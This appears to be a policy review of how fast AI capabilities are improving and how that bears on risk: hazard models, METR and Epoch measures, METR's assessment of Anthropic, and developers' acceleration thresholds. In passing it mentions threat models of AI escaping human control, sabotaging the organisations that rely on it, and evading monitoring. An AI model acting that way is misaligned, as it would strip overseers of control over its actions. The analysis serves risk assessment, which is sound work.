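The length of this buffer depends on how quickly other developers catch up, but defenders can still fall behind if the most advanced models improve too fast. Suppose the buffer is fixed at 18 months, so criminals get each new hacking capability 18 months after a leading developer first demonstrates it. A country's hospitals need 12 months to defend themselves against each one, and can work on only one at a time. If a new capability appears every two years, the hospitals are always ready six months early. If one appears every six months, they are six months early for the first,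 just in time for the second, six months late for the third and a year late for the fourth.

Toner accepts that the buffer might be too short if progress is very fast, especially if society has to deal with several new threats at once. A new technique could also suddenly improve the hacking ability of models that criminals already have. Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying the wide release of dangerous capabilities and forecasting them earlier. Toner is less optimistic that adaptation would protect people from AI systems that escape human control, because society has no experience with that kind of problem.

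Defenders can use AI too, and Bernardi and colleagues recommend that governments encourage this. If better tools halved the time the hospitals need for each threat to six months, they would keep up even with a new capability every six months. Keeping up therefore depends on whether defence speeds up along with attack. Finding and fixing software flaws might speed up that much, but passing a law or retraining thousands of hospital staff probably won't.

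Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of society's transformation will depend more on human and organisational change. If they are right, harms that require widespread adoption, such as large-scale job losses, should arrive more slowly than the models improve. That weakens the case for treating rapid capability growth as an emergency in itself. But slow institutions make the danger worse when attackers can adopt AI faster than defenders, as when a hospital has to wait for its procurement department to approve new software and a criminal doesn't.

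Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. They consider resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

These arguments rest mostly on reasoning and analogy. Bernardi and colleagues, Toner, and Kapoor and colleagues don't measure whether faster AI progress has led to more harm. Testing this would require measuring both AI progress and how well society can cope with it. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) sets out a way to develop the second measure. Researchers would define the outcome they care about, such as resilience to a forecast shock, identify the capacities that might produce it, and then design ways to measure those capacities. Until someone does this, an assessor may be able to tell that capabilities are improving quickly, but not whether that is too fast for society to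 cope.

### Whether slower progress is safer

Speed can also reduce danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, study catastrophes that would wipe out humanity or do similarly complete and permanent damage. They argue that faster technological progress would often make such a catastrophe less likely in the long run, even if it increased the risk for a while.

Their argument depends on the distinction between state risks and transition risks, which an EA Forum entry credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk comes from being in a dangerous situation, so it accumulates over time. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A transition risk, also called a step risk, comes from moving to a new situation, such as switching on an AI system unlike any before it.

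Suppose humanity has to pass through ten dangerous levels of technology before it reaches a safe one. If it spends a year at each level, with a hazard rate of 1 per cent a year, the total hazard is 0.10. If it moves twice as fast, it spends six months at each level and the total is 0.05. But if the danger comes from the ten steps themselves, and each adds a fixed 0.01, the total is 0.10 at either speed.

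Trammell and Aschenbrenner cover both cases by making the hazard rate proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). Doubling the speed multiplies the hazard rate by 2^ζ but halves the time humanity spends at each level, so the total hazard changes by a factor of 2^(ζ − 1).

| How the hazard rate responds to speed | ζ | Total hazard at normal speed | Total hazard at double speed |
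|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (pure state risk) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| In proportion | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| With the square of the speed | 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The adaptation argument amounts to the claim that ζ is greater than 1. In the hospital example, a new hacking capability is more dangerous if it arrives while defenders are still working on the previous one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner work out the consequences of different values of ζ but don't estimate its value for AI.

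Even if risk does depend on the state of technology, speed helps only if the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero. Otherwise, a catastrophe is certain at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the rate could fall because richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety, so faster growth would bring that fall forward. They also suggest that stagnation would be unsafe, because a world that kept returning to 1924 would repeat the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs and presumably eventually fail to survive them. The gains from speed can be small, though. In one illustration, humanity has a 65 per cent chance of long-term survival, and skipping ten years of risk raises it by about 0.7 percentage points.

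Safety spending can also make it less dangerous to do several risky things at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases reduces the risk from every biological experiment under way, but each laboratory still needs its own safety equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their model gives too much weight to shared protection such as monitoring.

The main result also assumes that everything affecting risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which technology accelerates but protection depends only on how much time has passed. The hazard rate is the level of technology multiplied by an exposure factor, which falls over time as 1/(1 + *t*)². If technology grows as (1 + *t*) to the power 0.5, the total hazard over all time is 2, and the chance of survival is e⁻², or about 14 per cent. If technology grows as (1 + *t*) to the power 1.5, the total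 hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Bernardi and colleagues worry about the same problem, but the outcome here is much worse.

Speeding up only some technologies can be better or worse than speeding up all of them. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers bringing superintelligent AI forward so that it can protect people from other dangerous technologies, such as synthetic biology. Researchers would then have less time to make the AI itself safe, which could cancel out the benefit. An alternative is differential technological development, which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. According to the reading-group post *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thought the state risks of waiting for AI were low compared with the step risk of AI itself, so he considered fast progress in computer hardware broadly undesirable.

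In slides presented in January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set out three conditions under which their argument would favour faster AI development. AI would have to speed up technology across the board. The danger would have to depend mainly on the state of technology, or rise not much more than proportionally with the speed of progress. Policymakers would also have to make the best trade-off between consumption and safety. These are strong assumptions, particularly the one about policymakers. Even if they hold, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say the result has no bearing on how strictly to regulate the use of AI, or on whether to slow down particular kinds of AI. In the abstract of a December 2025 version of the paper, they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

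Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the distinction to a single AI developer. State hazard builds up every month that a model of a given capability exists, and step hazard builds up with each gain in capability. Slowing down adds months of state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged, so it is worthwhile only if it has some other benefit. The obvious one is that the developer can use the time to learn how to make its models safer.

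Gan's numerical scenario relies on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than measured quantities. In the scenario, a developer going at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task, with a 75 per cent chance that humans irreversibly lose control along the way. Gan then tries several ways of slowing down.

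- Limiting capability research to 7.7 per cent of the developer's compute, instead of half, extends the 18 months to 30. If safety research achieves nothing, this *raises* the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.
- A 12-month pause at the start, with the freed compute going to safety research, lowers the probability by about 60 points if that research is as productive as the main scenario assumes. If half of what the developer learns early on no longer helps by the end, the reduction is about 44 points.
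- A 12-month pause at the start can help a little even if safety research is useless, lowering the probability by 4.7 points. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the developer later moves through the most dangerous levels faster. A similar pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk.

The benefit of the useless pause depends on step hazard being proportional to speed. Gan warns that if the hazard rises more than proportionally, the rush to catch up could add risk. The same average speed can therefore be safe or dangerous, depending on when the developer slows down and what it does with the time. Gan calls the productivity of safety research the crucial unknown and notes that nobody has measured how much this research reduces the hazard.

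These models cover the total risk over a long period, while a company's risk assessment usually covers the next few months or years. Faster progress can raise the near-term risk while lowering the total. If it doubled the risk this year but brought forward a much safer decade, humanity might be better off, but the company would still need stronger safeguards this year, so it would have to know that the risk was rising.

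In other cases, faster progress could lower the risk this year too. For instance, a developer's models might get better at finding and fixing flaws in hospital software, and hospitals might install the fixes before criminals could exploit the flaws.

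## How the rate of capability change is measured

Researchers mainly use four measures to track how capable successive AI models have been: the length of task a model can finish, its combined score on many tests, its training compute adjusted for better methods, and how well it predicts text before later training turns it into an assistant. Nobody keeps a continuous record of the chance that a model will help cause serious harm, so a company can't easily tell whether its risks are rising.

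### Time horizons

METR expresses a model's ability as a length of time. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then had AI models attempt the same tasks. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to the results to find each model's 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

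A simple version of the curve is *p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls on longer tasks. Suppose a model has a horizon of eight hours and β is 1. It succeeds on half of the tasks that take a person eight hours and on 80 per cent of those that take two. The horizon refers to the time a person needs, and the model itself might finish an eight-hour task in twenty minutes.

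METR originally estimated that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, but that figure is now out of date. The current version of the measure applies the same method to a larger set of tasks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page METR updates as it tests more models. When METR introduced this version in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raised the implied annual growth in horizons from about 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. Both estimates cover the same period, but METR had changed the tasks and the software for running them.

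The measure works less well as models improve. In early 2026, METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but it had few tasks that long, and for many of those it had estimated the human time instead of measuring it. METR also warns that it may skip some models because of limited capacity. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

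### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A test stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index uses item response theory, a statistical method also used to mark exams, to estimate each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. A model gets more credit for scoring 60 per cent on a hard test than on an easy one. The technical notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain that a model doesn't have to take every test, as long as the tests overlap enough to connect them.

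The unit is a point, which, unlike an hour, has no natural meaning. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150, so a point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models.

In an analysis of data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, while the best models without this training had gained 6. If the trend continues, the leading score will be about 170 at the start of 2027, with a 90 per cent prediction interval of 166 to 176. The trend for reasoning models is close to a straight line, so on this measure progress was fast from late 2024 to mid-2026 but did not keep getting faster.

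### Effective compute

Effective compute counts better training methods as extra compute. Researchers estimate it by comparing how much compute models from different years needed to reach the same capability. If last year's methods needed 10²⁶ operations to reach a certain score and this year's need a quarter of that, the methods have become four times as efficient. Multiplying this gain by the growth in actual compute gives the growth in effective compute. Epoch uses its index for this kind of comparison, to separate the effect of better software from that of larger training runs.

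The usual unit is a multiple per year, but a current figure is hard to get because developers rarely publish the compute and efficiency data behind it. Costs are a rough substitute. Mosaic's offer, mentioned earlier, to match GPT-3 for a tenth of the cost two years later implies about a threefold improvement each year, but part of that could have come from cheaper chips. The evidence about Anthropic is indirect. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the company's recent acceleration, which makes better methods a likely explanation.

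Effective compute measures what goes into a model, so doubling it doesn't make a model twice as capable. The measured increase in effective compute can also depend on which capability the researchers choose, because a new method might halve the compute needed to write good code without reducing the compute needed for biology.

### Pretraining loss

Developers first train a language model to predict the next fragment of text, a stage called pretraining. They then test it on text it has not seen. The loss is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next, so a lower loss is better. Perplexity, another common measure, is e raised to the power of the loss.

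In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own unpublished code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Assuming the losses use natural logarithms, the geometric mean probability that the models gave to the correct fragment of code rose from 37 to 47 per cent.

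*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to pretraining loss and finds that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model.

The break might be partly an artefact, a concern the philosopher Toby Ord raised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI had only a small amount of text to test on. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into fragments, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer fragments are harder to predict, so the loss per fragment can rise even if the model is just as good. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the early slope is probably too flat, which makes the later acceleration look too large.

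### Why slopes are uncertain

An assessor who knows capability levels only to within a factor of two can know almost nothing about how fast they are changing. Suppose the best model's measured time horizon rises from 2 hours to 8 hours in eight months. That is two doublings, so the doubling time is four months. But if each measurement could be off by a factor of two, the true figures might be 1 hour and 16 hours, which would mean four doublings and a doubling time of two months. They might also both be 4 hours, which would mean no growth.

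For a measure in points, the slope is the difference between two scores divided by the time between them. If each score has an independent standard error of σ, the standard error of the slope is √2 σ/*T*, where *T* is the time between the measurements, so tripling *T* cuts the standard error to a third. In the example above, two years at the same pace would take the horizon from 2 hours to 128 hours. With the same errors, the true number of doublings could be between four and eight, which gives a doubling time of three to six months. But a two-year average would not show an acceleration that began in the past three months, which may be what the assessor most wants to know.

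Rates of change calculated from ECI scores are unreliable when the models were released close together. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3.2 points more than GPT-5.4 Pro, released 49 days earlier, a rate of nearly 24 points a year. Claude Fable 5 followed 47 days later and scored only 0.8 points more, a rate of about 6 points a year. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for each of these models is more than 5 points wide, so neither rate means much on its own.

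Some errors affect the estimated time horizons more than their doubling time. If METR overestimated how long people take on every task by the same factor, every horizon would be too long but the doubling time would be correct. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation.

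That is good evidence for the long-run trend, but the reanalysis could not test for every source of error. For instance, METR might have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short. Since those tasks matter most for the newest models, METR would then underestimate recent growth. METR's own change of tasks had already shortened the doubling time by about a fifth, considerably more than any of ErnestScribbler's variations did.

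### What "twice as fast" means

An estimate of acceleration compares two slopes, so it is less certain than the estimate of either slope. It also depends on how capability is measured. The estimates below all cover the best models of the past few years.

| Measure | Comparison | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, earlier analysis | 8 points a year before April 2024, 15 after | 1.9 times |
| ECI, September 2026 data | 6 points a year without reasoning, 14 with it | 2.3 times |
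| METR time horizon | Before and after October 2024 | 1.4 times |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Before and after February 2026 | 7.1 times |

Both ECI rows come from Epoch AI and cover largely the same models. The earlier analysis uses data going back to December 2021, though Epoch AI warned that scores from before 2023 were very uncertain. The later analysis starts in 2023 and separates models by type as well as by date. Over roughly the same period, Epoch AI found a 90 per cent acceleration on the ECI but only 40 per cent on METR's time horizon. It found no acceleration on another measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks, though it had only about a year of earlier data to compare with. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their recent training at this kind of task.

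Even on a single test, the measured rate of progress depends on the scale used. Suppose a model solves 50 per cent of a set of problems, its successor solves 75 per cent six months later, and the next model solves 87.5 per cent six months after that. The gain fell from 25 percentage points to 12.5, so progress slowed by half on that scale, but the failure rate halved both times, so progress was steady on a proportional scale. A developer that promised to act if progress doubled in speed would have to specify the scale in advance. Otherwise, it could later choose whichever scale suited it.

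Epoch puts time horizons on a logarithmic scale before looking for acceleration, so it measures growth in doublings rather than hours. This is sensible for a quantity that tends to double, but nobody has shown that each doubling adds the same amount of risk. The most useful scale for risk assessment would be one where equal steps mean equal increases in risk, and none of the four measures works this way.

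### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders usually have to estimate a developer's pace from the models it releases. METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test results, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Lorica points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

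The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Technical notes titled *Epoch AI* describe an index built from about 300 models and hundreds of tests. Most of the tests are internal to Anthropic, so the index's scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's best models grew before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
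|---|---|
| Main estimate on the AECI | 1.9 |
| 95 per cent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 |

The confidence interval reflects noise in the scores but not uncertainty about the method. The wider range shows how much the result depends on the method, since a value of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. METR offers two possible reasons why the figure is lower when other developers are included. The index may have understated the capability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate their later improvement and make 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to public tests than its rivals do, which would make 1.4 too low.

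METR judges the current pace to be about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, a figure that also draws on other evidence. It applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a reliable way to check the result. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. News coverage left out some of these details. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

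METR also guesses that AI's help with research accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. If the pace has doubled and the contributions are additive, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without that help. METR calls this estimate substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

Readers can't check much of the reasoning. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was still able to publish its broadest conclusions and disclose which ones depended on redacted material. It also acknowledges that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way. According to Globaia, METR said the public has to rely on its judgement much more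 than would be ideal. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Unreleased models and other explanations

Unreleased models can strongly affect the estimated rate of change because they are usually the newest, and the points at the end of a line have a large effect on its slope. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI), Mowshowitz (2026) explains that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The jump came with Claude Mythos, a new and more powerful line of models. Adding the newer internal models makes that explanation much less convincing and raises the estimated acceleration from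 Anthropic's published 1.7 times to METR's 1.9 times.

Release dates can distort the measured rate even if every score is accurate. If a developer improves steadily and always waits three months before releasing a model, the public sees each advance late but measures the rate correctly. If the delay instead grows from one month to four over a year, the models released in that year contain only nine months of progress, and outsiders underestimate the pace by a quarter. If the delay shrinks, they overestimate it. Safety reviews can lengthen the delay and so make progress look slower from outside.

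A jump and a faster slope can also occur together. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph in several ways and finds that a jump at Mythos plus a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the data quite well. Two of the internal data points share dates with public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. dprkay takes these to be versions of the same models. If so, they add less independent evidence than they seem to.

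The blogger nostalgebraist accepts that progress has accelerated but questions the cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began in 2024, argues that OpenAI's models began improving roughly twice as fast when reasoning training arrived in 2024, while Anthropic's did not speed up in this way until late 2025. On this account, each company sped up once, by a similar factor, rather than the whole field doubling its pace twice. Anthropic may have benefited from reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

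The public scores don't easily refute that argument, and METR partly agrees with it about late 2025. METR bases its case for AI's role more on evidence that Anthropic redacted. A forecaster who knew only that the rate had doubled couldn't predict what it would do next, because that depends on the cause. If Anthropic was catching up with a known technique, its pace should level off at the new rate, but if AI is speeding up the research, each better model could raise the pace again.

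### Pachocki and Kaplan on loss as a limit

Pachocki published OpenAI's losses to support a proposal that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements. Developers would not pass each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone. Loss has some advantages for this purpose because developers already track it closely, it changes smoothly enough to forecast, and it doesn't reach a maximum score as ordinary tests do.

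Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but raised three objections to basing a limit on it.

His main objection is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a developer rewards a model for good answers. Much of recent progress on reasoning, coding and science comes from this stage. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists some of Kaplan's examples, with scores on Anthropic's index.

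| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but are more than 15 points apart, which is over a year of progress at the ECI's recent rate if the two scales are roughly alike. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, yet o3 scores 12 points higher. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years therefore did not show up in the loss.

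Kaplan also objects that developers can change the number without making a model safer, by adjusting the training data or the format of the test. Each company measures loss on its own code, so a loss of 0.8 at OpenAI isn't equivalent to a loss of 0.8 at Anthropic. Kaplan thinks only the slopes are comparable. Even slopes must be compared with some care, because a model has less room to improve on very predictable code.

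Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit could change how companies build their models. A developer that had reached the maximum permitted pretraining could put its extra compute into reinforcement learning, which he warns "may be a more dangerous path". Its models would keep improving without any change in the measure.

These objections are strong against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki's proposal already includes other measurements. Mowshowitz agrees that loss misses at least half of what matters, but still considers it useful, mainly for following one developer's models over time. He quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who calls loss a natural metric for limits. Kaplan's examples also come from a period when the loss barely moved. Since February 2026 it has been falling quickly, so a limit on it would now have an effect.

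Deciding where to set the limit is harder. Eliezer Yudkowsky, also quoted by Mowshowitz, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A developer can forecast that its next model will reach a loss of 0.70 without knowing whether that model could design a pathogen. Kaplan would combine several measures: general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's essays, by contrast, don't mention any outside check.

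### From general ability to risk

The four measures describe general ability, mostly on well-specified tasks, but real work is often less well specified. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with data from OpenAI and Google on tasks their staff gave to AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation implied.

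The difference in level is too large to ignore, but it doesn't prove the trend is wrong. Four months is a short time for estimating a slope, and staff may give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would hide some of the growth. Still, assessors shouldn't assume that a doubling on METR's tasks means a doubling in what AI can do inside a company or for a criminal.

Inferring risk from ability is harder still. Most of a 14-point rise on the ECI could come from mathematics and coding, with little change in how much a model would help someone make a weapon. An index also doesn't measure what access a customer has given the model. When the company in the earlier example let its model pay invoices, the risk jumped in a day without any change in the four measures.

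Safeguards can make risk and capability move in opposite directions. Suppose a developer's model would give useful answers to 40 per cent of dangerous biology questions without filters, and the developer's filters block 90 per cent of those answers. Users then get useful answers to 4 per cent of the questions. A year later, a new model could answer 60 per cent, but better filters block 99 per cent of those answers, so users get useful answers to only 0.6 per cent of the questions. Capability has risen by half, while the risk from ordinary users has fallen by 85 per cent. But someone who steals the weights and runs the new model without filters can get useful answers to 60 per cent of the questions.

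## Rates of progress used as danger thresholds

General measures of capability provide little information about any particular risk, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold at which they treat the speed of AI progress as a danger sign in itself. In November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its threshold.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for models that help people make biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could sabotage the organisations relying on them. It also sets one for automated research, partly because faster AI research alone could make all the other threats "develop very quickly".

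Suppose a developer's models are 12 months away from a weapons threshold and 18 months away from a sabotage threshold, and the safeguards for each take nine months to build. The developer has time for both. If the pace of progress then doubles, the thresholds are six and nine months away, so the weapons safeguards will be three months late and the sabotage safeguards will be ready only just in time. The developer would get no warning of this from either threshold, because its models haven't reached them yet.

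Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, out of concern that rapid and unpredictable advances could outpace its ability to evaluate new risks. In March 2025 it split the threshold into two levels. The lower level covered models that could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher one covered a dramatic acceleration in progress. By February 2026, when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found the lower level increasingly difficult to rule out and had to rely on more subjective judgements than it wanted.

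### Anthropic's definition of a doubling

Under version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. Its models might become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five, or AI progress might accelerate dramatically, probably because of automated research. The definition of dramatic acceleration has several conditions, each of which affects when the threshold is met.

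The basic condition is double the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities, meaning as much progress in one year as the baseline rate would produce in two. In Anthropic's example, compute and efficiency each grow threefold a year, so effective compute normally grows ninefold. Doubling that rate of progress means an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) in one year. Doubling the yearly multiple to 18 would equal only about 1.3 years of ordinary progress.

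Anthropic's threshold requires current progress to be twice as fast as each of two baselines. The first is the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. The second is the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Requiring three generations prevents one unusually good model from raising the second baseline.

The choice of baseline can determine whether progress has crossed a doubling threshold. Epoch AI's figures are 6 points a year without reasoning training and 14 with it. If the reasoning period counts as free of significant help from AI, a doubling would mean at least 28 points a year. If AI was already contributing substantially to research by then, the threshold could be as low as 12, and the recent pace would already exceed it.

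Anthropic must also find it plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. A company that doubled its pace by hiring more people or buying more chips wouldn't meet this condition. "Plausible" is a fairly low standard of proof, which is sensible because the causes of a speed-up are hard to separate.

Finally, the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues. Anthropic revised the threshold in July to settle a case its staff had been discussing. Suppose new ideas are getting harder to find, so progress without AI would have slowed from 15 points a year to 7, but help from AI keeps it at 15. AI has more than doubled what the pace would have been, but the pace hasn't changed. Anthropic wouldn't count this as crossing the threshold, because the trend might stay steady.

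That fits its stated aim of detecting the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, though Anthropic admits that the threshold has been difficult to put into practice. However, a company could hand most of its research to AI, and understand less and less of it, without progress ever doubling. The only other way to meet the threshold is for AI to be able to replace the entire research staff, and by then it might be late to discover the problem.

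### Progress and researchers' productivity

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, described the threshold as compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Some readers weren't sure whether this meant doubling the rate of progress or doubling the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress. The company called the change minor, but the two readings differ greatly.

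*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much extra research labour a doubling would take. In its model, capability depends on effective compute, and AI's help with research mainly speeds up the part that comes from better methods.

In Anthropic's example, training compute would still only triple in a year, so an 81-fold increase would require methods to become 27 times as efficient, which ordinarily takes three years. Methods would therefore have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. If methods accounted for two-thirds of ordinary progress instead of half, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it comes from AI.

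Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, using a standard economic formula called a Cobb-Douglas function:

Rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute doesn't grow faster than before, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up. Improving methods two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, so the labour needed keeps growing. Cotra estimates that after several months the necessary gain is perhaps tenfold. This is equivalent to giving each researcher ten days of working time per calendar day, which is much more useful than having ten times as many researchers.

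By the same reasoning, doubling research labour would speed up progress in methods by a factor of √2 (about 1.4) and overall progress by a factor of about 1.2. A threshold based on productivity would therefore be reached much earlier than Anthropic's.

The tenfold figure is close to what Anthropic's staff report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes informal Slack polls in which employees voted with emoji and, on average, estimated a productivity gain of about 12 times from their best internal model. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. People can easily misjudge their own productivity, so the match only weakly supports Cotra's estimate.

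The estimate is also very sensitive to the assumption that labour and compute matter equally. If labour has an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, improving methods three times as fast takes about 5 times as much labour. With an exponent of 0.3, it takes about 39 times as much. Cotra says the true gain could plausibly be substantially more or less than tenfold.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, adds that some of the recent speed-up came from progress getting easier, for instance through reinforcement learning, so not all of it required more research effort. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the increase. On Cotra's assumptions, with methods accounting for half of ordinary progress, AI would then have multiplied labour by about 4.6, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

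Anthropic's definition requires the acceleration to continue, and Davidson's argument also bears on whether it will. If a doubling occurs without a shortage of compute for experiments, that is evidence against the view that such a shortage would stop AI from speeding up research at all, but compute could still become a bottleneck later. Davidson sees strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence. Mowshowitz reports that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis.

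### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

OpenAI sets its threshold at a much larger speed-up. In the April 2025 version of its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for self-improvement if it can work as a superhuman research scientist. It also reaches that level if it causes a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of that shorter time, and the faster pace has to last several months. At this level, OpenAI would have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so these criteria may change.

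Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one level for models that can automate the work of its research teams and another for acceleration. A model reaches the acceleration level if developers have used it to speed up AI development and progress is substantially faster than historical rates. Google DeepMind doesn't give a number for "substantially". According to FutureSearch, the documentation for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon model lists both levels as not reached. FutureSearch forecasts a roughly 30 per cent chance that the company will report by late 2027 that a model has reached one of them.

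| Developer | Speed-up required | Baseline | When it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 times | The faster of the expected rate and the best sustained rate, both without significant help from AI | When observed or expected |
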